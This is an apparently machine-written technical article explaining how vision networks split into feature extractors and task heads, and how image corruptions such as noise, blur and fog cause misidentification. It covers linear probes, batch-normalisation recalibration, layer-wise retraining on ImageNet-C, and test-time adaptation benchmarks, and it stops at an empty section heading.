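# Feature extractors and task heads in computer vision: how corrupted image features lead to misidentification

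## How a vision network divides into a feature extractor and a task head

A neural network that names the object in a photograph usually works in two stages. A large first part, the feature extractor (also called the backbone or encoder), turns the image into a list of numbers, the features. A much smaller part, the task head, turns those numbers into the answer to one question, such as which class the object belongs to, where it is in the picture, whose face it is, or how a robot's arm should move.

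When such a network misidentifies a cat as a dog, the features may be wrong, or the head may be misclassifying good features. The distinction matters mostly because it tells an engineer which part to retrain. Retraining the head won't help if the features no longer contain any information about the cat. If the error comes from a few weights in the last layer, retraining the whole extractor takes much more computation than correcting those weights.

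### From pixels to an answer

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) described the ResNets, a family of networks that researchers still use as feature extractors. The 50-layer version takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. Most of its layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter, often a 3 × 3 grid of weights, across its input and records how well each spot matches the filter. Each filter produces one map of these matches, so a layer with many filters produces many maps. The network also rescales the values after every convolution, a step called batch normalisation. The maps get smaller and more numerous through the network, from 256 maps of 56 × 56 to 512 of 28 × 28, then 1,024 of 14 × 14, and finally 2,048 of 7 × 7. The network then averages each of the final maps to a single number.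 The list of these 2,048 averages is the image's feature vector, z = f(x), where x is the image and f is all the computation so far.

The head is one linear layer. He and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so the head holds 1,000 weight vectors, one per class, each with 2,048 entries. For class k it computes

w_k · z + b_k

which means: multiply each feature by the weight that class k gives it, add up the products, and add a constant b_k, the bias. The result is the logit of class k. A final function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities that sum to one. It keeps their order, so the class with the highest logit is the answer.

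Many newer extractors are transformers, the architecture behind language models. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector, and added information about its position. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They also included an extra vector, the class token, which doesn't represent any patch. Every layer updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, and after the last layer the class token's vector is z. The head works the same way whichever kind of extractor produced z.

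A linear classifier suits a photograph with one main object. A detector has to find several objects, and averaging the feature maps would discard their locations, so its head works directly on the maps. In Mask R-CNN, one part of the network proposes rectangles that may contain an object. For each rectangle, a class head computes logits from the features inside it, and a box head computes corrections to its edges. Because separate heads compute the class and the box, a detector can draw an accurate box around a cat and still label it "dog".

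Other heads have no trained weights. A face-matching system stores one feature vector, called an embedding, for each known person, then computes the embedding of a new photograph and picks the nearest stored one. CLIP, a model that turns both images and sentences into embeddings, names objects by comparing a picture's embedding with those of candidate captions. When all embeddings have length one, this kind of head works like a linear classifier. The squared distance between embeddings u and v is then 2 − 2u·v, so the nearest stored vector is the one with the largest dot product, and the stored vectors serve as the weights w_k.

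A robot's action head outputs movements rather than a class label. In *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025), the extractor feeds a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements. Because the head outputs no label, a misidentification shows only when the arm goes to the wrong object.

### From hand-made features to shared extractors

The division between feature extractor and task head is older than deep learning. Researchers used to design the extractor by hand. Two such extractors, SIFT and HOG, summarise the directions of brightness edges in small regions of an image. A separate classifier, often a support vector machine, learned to sort images by those summaries.

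Donahue, Jia and colleagues showed in *DeCAF* (2013) that a trained network could supply features in place of hand-made ones. They trained a convolutional network on ImageNet, froze it (kept its weights unchanged) and fitted simple classifiers to the numbers in its upper layers. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, a linear support vector machine trained on 30 images per class reached 86.9% accuracy. The best earlier method, which fed five kinds of hand-made features into a more elaborate classifier, had reached 84.3%. As Donahue and colleagues point out, the comparison slightly favors the learned features, because only they drew on ImageNet.

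*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) gives clearer evidence of where the gain came from. Razavian and colleagues used 4,096 features from OverFeat, a publicly available network, to tell 200 species of birds apart. Earlier work using SIFT and colour features with a support vector machine had reached 17.3% accuracy. OverFeat's features with a linear support vector machine reached 53.3%, and 61.8% after some simple processing and the addition of cropped and rotated training images. The heads were similar in all these tests, so the features account for most of the improvement. One hand-built method reached 56.8%, but it used annotations of the birds' body parts. For image search, the researchers dropped the classifier and compared the feature vectors by distance.

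After that, the main reason to share one extractor among many heads was that training an extractor takes far more images and computing than training a linear head. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a seven-billion-parameter extractor from Meta that learned from about 1.7 billion images without human labels. The paper reports that, with the extractor frozen, results match or beat those of the best systems in object detection, segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel), depth estimation and 3D view estimation. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) also freezes a smaller version of this extractor and trains only light heads on brain scans. Freezing is optional, and *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* compares it with fine-tuning (further training of the extractor on the new task) and training from scratch on four simulated manipulation tasks.

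The drawback of sharing a frozen extractor is that if it confuses two things in fog, every head that uses its features will confuse them too.

### Why the direction of a shift matters

An image corruption is a change to the picture, such as noise, blur or fog, that leaves the object in it the same. The extractor usually produces somewhat different features for the altered picture. Corrupted features are features that differ from those the extractor would produce for the same object in a clean image, whatever caused the difference.

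Call the right class a and a wrong class b. On the clean image, the logit of a exceeds the logit of b by

w_a·z + b_a − w_b·z − b_b.

Now let the features move by d, from z to z + d. The gap becomes

w_a·(z + d) + b_a − w_b·(z + d) − b_b.

Subtract the old gap from the new one. The biases cancel, and so does everything with z in it, which leaves

change in the gap = (w_a − w_b)·d.

An image's margin is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. If the margin is negative, the network misidentifies the image. When there are many classes, a shift in the features can give a different wrong class the highest logit among the wrong classes, so the formula must be applied to each wrong class separately.

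For example, a toy network might have two features, two classes and no biases, with weights w_cat = (1, 0) and w_dog = (0, 1.5). Suppose a picture of a cat produces the features z = (2, 1).

| Shift d | Length of d | New features | Cat logit | Dog logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | (1.4, 1.2) | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| (1.5, 1.0) | 1.80 | (3.5, 2) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

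The short shift changes the prediction from cat to dog. The other shift is nearly three times as long but leaves the margin unchanged, because (1.5, 1.0) is perpendicular to w_cat − w_dog = (1, −1.5) and so raises both scores equally. The shortest shift that changes the prediction points directly opposite to (1, −1.5) and has length 0.5 / 1.80, or about 0.28.

Direction matters much more in real feature vectors, which have thousands of entries. With 2,048 features, only one direction changes the gap between two given classes, and the 2,047 directions perpendicular to it leave the gap unchanged. A shift in a random direction has on average only about 1/45 of its length (one over the square root of 2,048) along that one direction. Real corruptions don't shift features at random, so this figure can't be used to predict accuracy in fog. It does explain how features can move a long way without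 harm, and how someone who chooses the direction can do a lot of harm with a small shift.

### Four ways to err

Corruption can move an image's features, as it did with the shift (−0.6, 0.2). For the corrupted cat image, the extractor then computes a vector that a clean dog image might have produced. The head receives only this vector, so it classifies the cat as a dog.

The features can also fade. Suppose a poor picture halves every feature. The cat's vector becomes (1, 0.5), with logits 1 and 0.75, and "cat" still wins. Without biases, shrinking alone can never change the answer, because it scales all logits equally. Now give the dog class a bias of 0.3. The clean picture yields 2 against 1.8, so the answer is still "cat", but the faded one yields 1 against 1.05, and the answer becomes "dog". As the features approach zero, the biases determine the answer, and they contain no information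 about the picture. Fading is a kind of movement, but it deserves separate treatment because its direction is known in advance.

Features can also measure something other than the object. Suppose we add a third feature that measures grass, and most of the dogs in the training photographs stood on lawns, so the dog class learned a weight of 1 on grass. A cat on a lawn gives (2, 1, 1). Its logits are 2 for cat and 2.5 for dog, even though the two numbers that describe the animal have not changed. Features that belong to the object itself are called core features, and those that only tend to accompany it, such as grass, are called spurious features.

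Sometimes the features are sound but the head weights them badly. With w_dog = (0, 2.5), the head classifies the clean cat from the first example as a dog, because the dog score is 2.5 and the cat score is 2. Too few training images would be enough to produce such a weight.

The lawn example shows that the features and the head can both contribute to an error. The extractor passed grass along, but the first two features still represented the animal, and a head that gave grass no weight would have identified it correctly. Whether the features or the head failed depends on how cleanly the animal can be separated from the lawn in a real vector of thousands of numbers, and we can't determine this from the wrong answer alone.

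### Tests that tell them apart

The oldest of the usual tests is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, froze a trained network, took the features of one layer at a time, and trained a separate linear classifier on each to predict the class. The training never touches the network itself; they compare the probes to thermometers. On ResNet-50 the probe's error on ImageNet was 0.99 at the pixels, 0.77 about halfway up, and 0.31 after the last block. (They averaged each map to one number first, so the probe at the pixels apparently had three average colours to work with. The steady decline is a bit less impressive than it looks.)

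Features become easier to use higher in the network. The amount of information about the object cannot increase, since each layer computes only from the one below and can lose information but never add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the same file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain everything in the photograph, but nobody could quickly recognise the lion from them.

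To diagnose an error, a researcher trains a linear probe on the features of corrupted images, using the correct labels, and tests it on other corrupted images. If the probe succeeds where the original head fails, the features still contain the class information in a form that a linear head could use. For example, if fog added the same vector to every image's features, the original head might make serious errors, but changing its biases would fully cancel the shift. If the probe also fails, the class information is either lost or present in a form that no linear classifier can use, and the probe can't show which.

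A more powerful probe might untangle it, but the probe's own contribution is then hard to determine. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this problem for language models, where most of the work on probes has happened. One check, from Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and measure how much better it does on the real ones. Linear probes tend to do well on this check and non-linear ones badly. Another check is to probe a network with random weights. When Alain and Bengio did this on handwritten digits, untrained layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

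The more serious limit applies even to a perfect probe. Belinkov stresses that a probe can show that the features contain some information, but not whether the network uses it. He cites an experiment in which a property never varied in the training data, and so was useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the network's features. The margin formula shows how this can happen in a vision network. If w_cat and w_dog give grass the same weight, the grass entry of w_cat − w_dog is zero. A probe could then detect grass perfectly, even though grass would have no effect on the network's choice between cat and dog.

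Retraining one part of the network comes closer to testing how the features are used. A researcher freezes the extractor and trains a new head, and if the errors go away, the old features were good enough. (If the head is just the last linear layer, the new head is itself a linear probe.) But a retrained part can fail for reasons unrelated to the features below it. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained an eight-layer network on half of the ImageNet classes and got 62.5% accuracy. They then froze its lower layers, reset the upper ones to random values, and trained those again on the same images. The frozen features were good enough, because the original network had reached 62.5% with them. Yet when the frozen part ended at layer 3, 4, 5 or 6, the network did not regain all of its accuracy, and the loss was worst at 4 and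 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other while they trained together, and retraining the upper layers alone did not recover that arrangement. A failed retraining from the middle of the network is therefore weak evidence against the features. The problem almost disappears closer to the top, so it is of little concern when only the last layer is retrained.

The most direct test is to replace corrupted features with clean ones. Belinkov describes studies in which researchers intervene in a network's internal representations to find out what its output depends on. For images, one can run a clean photograph and a corrupted copy through the same network, and replace some of the copy's features with the original's before they reach the head. The swap has to be partial because the head computes only from the feature vector, so replacing the whole vector would always restore the clean answer.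 In the toy network, the corrupted cat had features (1.4, 1.2). Restoring only the first feature gives (2, 1.2), which scores 2 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog", so the network answers "cat". Restoring only the second gives (1.4, 1), which scores 1.4 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog", so the answer is still "dog". The drop in the first feature therefore caused the error, and the rise in the second would have been harmless by itself. The same test can be done in earlier layers by replacing some of the maps or patches.

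### Where to make the cut

All of this assumes an agreed boundary between the extractor and the head. When both parts were trained together, as in ResNet, there is no natural boundary, because training adjusted every layer to lower the same error. The scale of the features is also arbitrary, since multiplying every feature by ten and dividing every head weight by ten leaves all the logits unchanged. A statement like "the features moved by 0.6" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the head's weights. The product (w_a − w_b)·d stays the same under such rescaling, which is one more reason to prefer it to the length of d.

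Researchers divide networks at different points. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave their transformer a head with a hidden layer for its first round of training, then replaced that head with a single linear layer for each new task. If the hidden layer is counted as part of the extractor, the same network has different features. Donahue and colleagues compared three places to divide a network by testing features from each with a linear support vector machine on Caltech-101. Layer 6 gave the highest accuracy, at 84.8%, compared with 77.1% for layer 5 and 83.2% for layer 7, which was just below the original classifier.

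In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in a modern extractor trained to match images to captions. They froze it and attached heads for classification, detection, depth, tracking and language to one layer after another. The best layer differed from task to task, and for most tasks performance fell steeply towards the end of the network. They explain that the last several layers (six, in one of the smaller models) work as a decoder, which turns general features into the single summary that caption matching requires. On this account, part of the extractor behaves like a head for the training task.

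Where a researcher divides the network can change the diagnosis. Bolya and colleagues also connected a language model to the largest version of their network after layer 41, layer 47 or the last layer, 50, and then trained further. The average scores on questions about documents, charts and diagrams were 65.5, 65.9 and 56.6, respectively. A researcher who divides the network after layer 50 would conclude that the extractor is poor at reading documents, even though the features at layer 47 are good and the last three layers suit a different task.

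## Noise, blur and weather on ImageNet photographs

Noise and blur are the easiest corruptions to study, because a program can add them to any labelled photograph without changing its correct label. If a network recognises the clean copy and misidentifies the noisy one, the noise caused the error, and a researcher can compare the features of the two copies. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test set for this work.

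### ImageNet-C and its scores

They started from ImageNet's validation photographs, which networks don't train on, and wrote programs for 15 corruptions.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the graininess of light itself), impulse noise (from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
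| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the whole set. Where they could, they also added random variation, so that every photograph has its own fog cloud. A smaller edition, CIFAR-10-C, does the same to the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Networks should not train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how they cope with damage they have not met before. (Earlier researchers had found that training on one type of blur was not enough to handle the others.)

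To score a network on corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates E at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (E_1,c + … + E_5,c for AlexNet)

Dividing a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error accounts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change of brightness does. The average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

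The ResNet-50 described in the last section scored 76.7, which measures its error relative to AlexNet's, not the percentage of photographs it got wrong. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) gives the same network's average accuracy on ImageNet-C as 39.2%, so it got 60.8% of the corrupted photographs wrong. Given its score of 76.7, AlexNet must have got roughly 79% wrong. On clean photographs, ResNet-50's error rate is 23.9%.

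A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's error on clean photographs before dividing, so it measures only how much corruption increases the error. On this score, Hendrycks and Dietterich found no real progress from AlexNet to ResNet, and perhaps a slight decline. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted photographs mainly because they made fewer errors on all photographs.

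### Batch normalisation and its stored averages

One cause of these errors is the rescaling step that ResNet applies after every convolution, batch normalisation. For each feature map, it takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the values, over all positions in the map and all images in the batch (the group of images that the network processes together). It replaces each value v with

(v − μ) / σ

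and then multiplies by a trained scale and adds a trained shift. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. In use, the network may receive a single image, and its answer shouldn't depend on whatever other images arrive with it. So it uses stored values of μ and σ, which are running averages over the training photographs. Those photographs were clean.

Suppose one map responds to fur. Over clean photographs, its values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a cat's ear gives 12, which normalises to (12 − 10)/2 = 1. Fog weakens the contrast, so the ear now gives 5, and over foggy photographs the map has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. With the stored statistics from clean photographs, the ear's value normalises to (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5. ResNet sets negative values to zero after this step, so the ear's value becomes zero (leaving aside the trained scale and shift).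 With the foggy photographs' own statistics, it normalises to (5 − 4)/1 = 1, the same as in the clean photograph.

The repair is exact because the fog in this example turned every v into 0.5v − 1. If a corruption turns every v into av + c, with a positive, then the mean becomes aμ + c and the standard deviation becomes aσ. The normalised value is

(av + c − aμ − c) / (aσ) = (v − μ) / σ

and both a and c have cancelled. Real fog behaves only roughly like this. Noise doesn't behave like this at all, since it adds a different random amount to every pixel. New statistics can bring a noisy map back to the level and spread that later layers expect, but they can't take the noise out.

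Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, checked whether the statistics depend on the corruption or on the objects in the pictures. In a randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50, two batches of different clean photographs had very similar means and variances, and so did two batches of different noisy photographs. A clean batch and a noisy batch differed more, even when they contained the same photographs. They also compared the features of clean and noisy copies by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity fell as the noise became more severe, and recomputing the statistics raised it at all five severities. In one example, the network classified a corrupted photograph of a German shepherd as a beaver, and recomputing the statistics corrected the error.

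### What new statistics recover

Schneider and colleagues measured the effect on all of ImageNet-C. They replaced the stored means and variances of a ResNet-50 with ones computed from the corrupted photographs, separately for each corruption and severity. They used no labels and did not change the trained weights of the extractor or the head. The mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%.

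That result used all 50,000 photographs with the same damage. With few images the new averages are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blended them with the stored ones:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_stored + n/(N + n) · μ_new

Here n is the number of new images, and N is the number of images the stored average counts as. If N is 16, a single new image gets a weight of 1/17. One image lowered the mCE to 71.4, and eight lowered it to 65.0. Benz and colleagues, who used 32 images and no blending, reached 64.9. The method assumes that the images share a corruption, which is reasonable for a car in a sandstorm but much less so for a website that receives photographs from thousands of cameras.

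ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean photographs correctly. Corruption lowered its accuracy by 36.9 points, and new normalization statistics restored 11.5 of them, a little under a third. The photographs recovered this way still held enough information to identify the object, and the existing filters and head could use it once the scale was right. The extractor had failed on these photographs, but fixing it required no retraining. The remaining two thirds of the drop could come from lost detail or from features that changed in ways rescaling can't undo, and this experiment can't separate the two.

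Schneider and colleagues also compared the size of the feature shift with the number of errors. For each corruption and severity they computed the Wasserstein distance between clean and corrupted features in every layer. It measures how far one must move one cloud of values to turn it into the other. For a single feature with bell-shaped values it is

√((μ_1 − μ_2)² + (σ_1 − σ_2)²)

so it grows with a mismatch in either the mean or the spread. Larger distances went with more errors. Within a single corruption, a straight line predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 points on average. When they fitted the line on one corruption and applied it to others in the same group, the predictions missed by 5 to 15 points.

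Heavier fog probably pushes features further in much the same direction, so the harm grows with the length of the shift. A different corruption pushes features in a different direction, so a shift of the same length does a different amount of harm. This would make the result consistent with the last section, where the direction of a shift mattered more than its length.

Training on distorted pictures also helps, and combining it with adaptation helps more. A ResNet-50 trained with two such methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, reached 58.1% on ImageNet-C without adaptation and 64.5% with it. Networks that never store batch statistics avoid part of the problem. Two such ResNet-50s had mCEs of 72.0 and 72.4, which is better than the ordinary network's 76.7 without adaptation but much worse than its 62.2 with it.

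The gain vanished, however, in networks trained on far more pictures. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet. When it was trained on ImageNet alone, new statistics improved its score from 66.6 to 56.7 mCE. When it was trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images, they changed the score only from 51.7 to 51.6. In the largest version, new statistics slightly worsened the score, from 45.7 to 47.3. The stored averages were therefore a serious weakness only in networks trained on about a million clean photographs.

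### Retraining one block at a time

New statistics change only the scale of the features. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of changing the weights as well. They trained a ResNet-26 on clean CIFAR-10, then retrained one part of it on a small set of labelled corrupted pictures and froze the rest. Practitioners usually retrain the last layers, because the early ones detect simple features, such as edges, that most tasks share.

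When images were corrupted, retraining the first block worked best. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 52.6% without retraining, 79.9% after retraining the whole network, and 82.8% after retraining the best single block. On ImageNet-C, the figures were 18.2%, 50.7% and 51.6%, so retraining one block was only slightly better than retraining the whole network. The advantage on CIFAR-10-C also shrank as the number of labelled pictures grew.

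For other kinds of change, retraining other parts of the network worked best. When the new pictures showed different members of the same class, such as vegetables absent from the training set, the best part to retrain was a middle block. For spurious correlations, it was the last layer. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, retraining the last layer reached 86.2%, against 82.2% for retraining everything. The last layer also did best on Waterbirds, which shows birds on misleading backgrounds. Matching the layer to the change helped in a transformer too. On tissue images from different hospitals, where the lighting varies, retraining only the first layer of a CLIP model gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for all layers and 90.1% for the last.

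Lee and colleagues then repeated the corruption tests without labels. They used MEMO, which makes several altered copies of a test image, averages the network's predictions for them, and adjusts the weights to make the average prediction more confident. They either reset the weights after each image or kept the changes for the next one ("online").

| Part adapted | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, online |
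|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Everything | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| First two layers | 69.0 | 75.5 | – | – |
| First block | – | – | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

The 1.8% result shows the danger of adapting without labels. MEMO rewards confident predictions whether or not they are correct, and each update starts from the last, so bad updates can compound. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to distortion of the network's previously learned features. Freezing the later layers limits this distortion.

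The last-layer results are weaker evidence than they look, because they show only that making the head more confident doesn't help, which is unsurprising. A better head might still exist, and a linear probe trained with correct labels could find it. The ImageNet-C results are also much less impressive than the CIFAR-10-C ones. The best is 2.5 points above no adaptation, and adapting the first layer alone made performance slightly worse.

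### Why the first layer can undo a corruption

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a network of two layers that outputs a single number:

f(x) = v · φ(Bx)

The matrix B is the first layer, φ sets negative values to zero, and v is the head. Suppose a corruption multiplies every image by the same matrix A, and that A is invertible, meaning that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes it. Replace the first layer with BA⁻¹. On a corrupted image Ax, it computes

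BA⁻¹Ax = Bx

which is exactly what the old first layer computed on the clean image. The head receives clean features and needs no change.

Changing only the head may not work, even if the corruption is invertible. For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the answer depends only on the left one, so the first layer uses only that pixel. If a corruption swaps the pixels, the frozen first layer passes on the original right pixel and discards the original left one. If the two pixels are unrelated, no choice of v can then recover the answer. A new first layer could recover it by using the pixel on the right.

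In the reverse case, the images stay the same but the correct outputs are all multiplied by a number t. Multiplying the head's weights v by t makes the outputs correct again, but changing the first layer's weights B may not. For example, if t is −1 and all the weights in v are positive, no choice of B can make v · φ(Bx) negative, because φ never outputs a negative number.

Neither argument explains why retraining everything should do worse than retraining the first layer, since retraining everything could also change only the first layer. For a network without φ, Lee and colleagues prove that there are cases with few training images where retraining the first layer ends with no error on the new data, while retraining both layers always leaves some. When both layers change to fit the new images, the head no longer suits the first layer for kinds of input that those few images didn't include.

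The theory fits some ImageNet-C corruptions better than others. Lee and colleagues count brightness changes and Gaussian blur among those that fit, while pixelation doesn't fit because it discards information and so can't be inverted. Noise doesn't fit either, because its random pattern changes from image to image and no fixed matrix can describe it.

### Does the best repair mark the fault?

Retraining the first block works best in these results, but that doesn't necessarily mean the network went wrong there. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that can test this inference. They took a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10, damaged one part by adding noise to its weights, and then retrained each part in turn. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

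| Part retrained | First block damaged | Second block damaged | Third block damaged | Last layer damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that retraining the damaged part works better than retraining any other part. The first three columns support this, but the last column is an exception. When the last layer was damaged, retraining the third block gave 92.0% and retraining the last layer gave 91.8%, a difference well within the experimental error. The third block can apparently learn to produce whatever features the damaged head needs. A researcher who knew only that retraining the third block had worked could not tell whether that block or the last layer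 was damaged.

If retraining only the head removes the errors, that is safer evidence of where the fault lies, for the reason given in the last section. When the third block was damaged, retraining the last layer brought accuracy to only 62.0%. If retraining the extractor removes the errors, however, the features may have been bad, or the extractor may have adapted to a bad head.

Real corruptions also make the fault harder to locate, because they change the picture and leave the network's weights intact, so no part of the network is broken. Adjusting the first block works well because that block is closest to the change and can undo it before other layers mix its effects together. Locating the fault therefore means finding the part of the network where the error is easiest to correct, and that part can vary with the method of repair and the amount of data.

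*WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies adaptation with a small budget of labels. In its comparison of layers, updating only the head was the most stable choice, while updating intermediate or deeper layers often did harm. This need not contradict the first-block result, because each update relied on a single label, which is very little evidence for changing a whole block of weights. The head may have been the safest part to update even if it wasn't the source of the errors.

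*FORGE* (2026), a method for small vision networks on microcontrollers, ranks layers by how much recalibrating them helps on CIFAR-10-C. Recalibrating all 21 layers gained 18.4 points, and about three layers were enough for 93% of the full recovery. The largest gain, 19.6 points, came from recalibrating only the best eight, because recalibrating the others slightly hurt performance. Five of the six most useful layers stayed the same under a different set of corruptions.

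A repair can also become visible at a later layer than the one where it happened. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) tracks the probability of the right class from layer to layer, in networks before and after fine-tuning on blurred or noisy images. The original and fine-tuned networks start at about the same probability, but the right class takes the lead at an earlier layer after fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the improvement may be located where the two probability curves separate, and adds that this needs more investigation. More investigation is needed because a small change in the first layers could also produce a gap that only shows several layers later.

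### Extractors of 2025 and 2026

Current extractors do far better on ImageNet-C than ResNet-50, which is now an old network. *DINOv3* compares several of these newer extractors by freezing each one, training a linear head on clean ImageNet photographs, and testing on corrupted ones. The ImageNet-C score is apparently the mCE, so lower is better.

| Extractor | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score |
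|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 40.0 |

If the score is the mean corruption error (mCE), DINOv3's head misclassifies about 15% of corrupted photographs, against 11.6% of clean ones. Every extractor had the same simple kind of head, and no head was trained on corrupted photographs, so the differences between extractors come from their features. These differences no longer follow clean accuracy, although they did in 2019. SigLIP 2, which was trained by matching images with text, is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs but much less accurate on corrupted ones.

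Learning without human labels can't by itself explain DINOv3's score. Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023), in *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, froze six ResNet-50 extractors that had also learned without labels and gave each a linear head. Their mCEs ranged from 70.5 to 76.0, at best a modest improvement on the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.7. The comparison is approximate because the six extractors' averages include four extra corruptions. On fog, all six scored worse than the ordinary network, at 79 to 90 against 66. DINOv3 differs from them in architecture, size and training data, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

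Among the newer networks, repair still helps mid-sized transformers, although the original method doesn't apply to them. Transformers generally use layer normalisation, which computes a fresh mean and standard deviation for each vector, so they have no stored averages to go out of date. They do have a trained scale and shift for each feature, which most current methods adjust while the network runs.

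Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ZOTTA*, compared such methods on the transformer ViT-Base, using ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Without adaptation, its accuracy was 55.5%. Their own method, which adjusts selected normalisation layers, reached 66.6%, and the best of the slower methods, DeYO, reached 68.2%. Of the two methods that leave the extractor unchanged, T3A, which adjusts the stored example for each class in the head, reached 56.9%, and LAME, which adjusts only the outputs, fell to 54.1%. This comparison has the same weakness as the last-layer results above, since none of the methods uses labels. Still, the best head-only method gained 1.4 points, while the methods that adapt the extractor gained 4.1 to 12.7.

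Adaptation remains risky. TENT, an older method, raised the network's accuracy on most corruptions but cut it from 65.7% to 2.3% on fog. Small differences between the leading methods also mean little, because papers report different results for the same method. *DOME* (2026) reports 66.7% for its own method and 66.4% for DeYO, but Zhang and colleagues report a figure 1.8 points higher for DeYO.

The first layers seem to have largely lost their special advantage. *Mint* (2025) adapts CLIP on CIFAR-10-C and compares updating different parts of the extractor. Updating the first layer gave 63.6%, updating the last block gave 63.4%, and updating the normalisation layers throughout the network gave 71.0%. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) likewise finds that tuning normalisation layers gives the most consistent gains on ImageNet-C. Zhang and colleagues group each layer's features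 from 64 clean and 64 corrupted images into two clusters, then update the layers whose clusters most clearly separate clean from corrupted. They also suggest that one may freeze the shallow layers, which Lee and colleagues retrained.

None of these experiments adapts DINOv3. The closest evidence on it comes from Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026). In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, they trained linear probes on clean CIFAR-10 features from every layer of 15 extractors and tested them on five corruptions from CIFAR-10-C. They also probed the steps inside each layer. On average, a probe on an earlier layer did better than one on the final output, as would be expected if the late layers were spoiling the features of corrupted images. As the corruption became more severe, the best place to probe moved earlier and its advantage over the final output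 grew.

DINOv3 had almost nothing to gain. In the version with about 300 million weights, the ordinary final output gave 95.6% under changed contrast, 87.5% under motion blur and 88.4% under speckle noise. The best location in the network added only 0.1, 0.0 and 0.5 points, even though Odonnat and colleagues picked it after seeing the test results. An older supervised transformer of the same size gained 1.4, 2.7 and 3.5 points. Across all their datasets, extractors with more pretraining had less to gain. They warn that the extractors also differ in other ways, so pretraining may not be the cause. Still, Schneider and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2020, when pretraining on 3.5 billion images removed the benefit of new statistics.

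### When the head reads every patch

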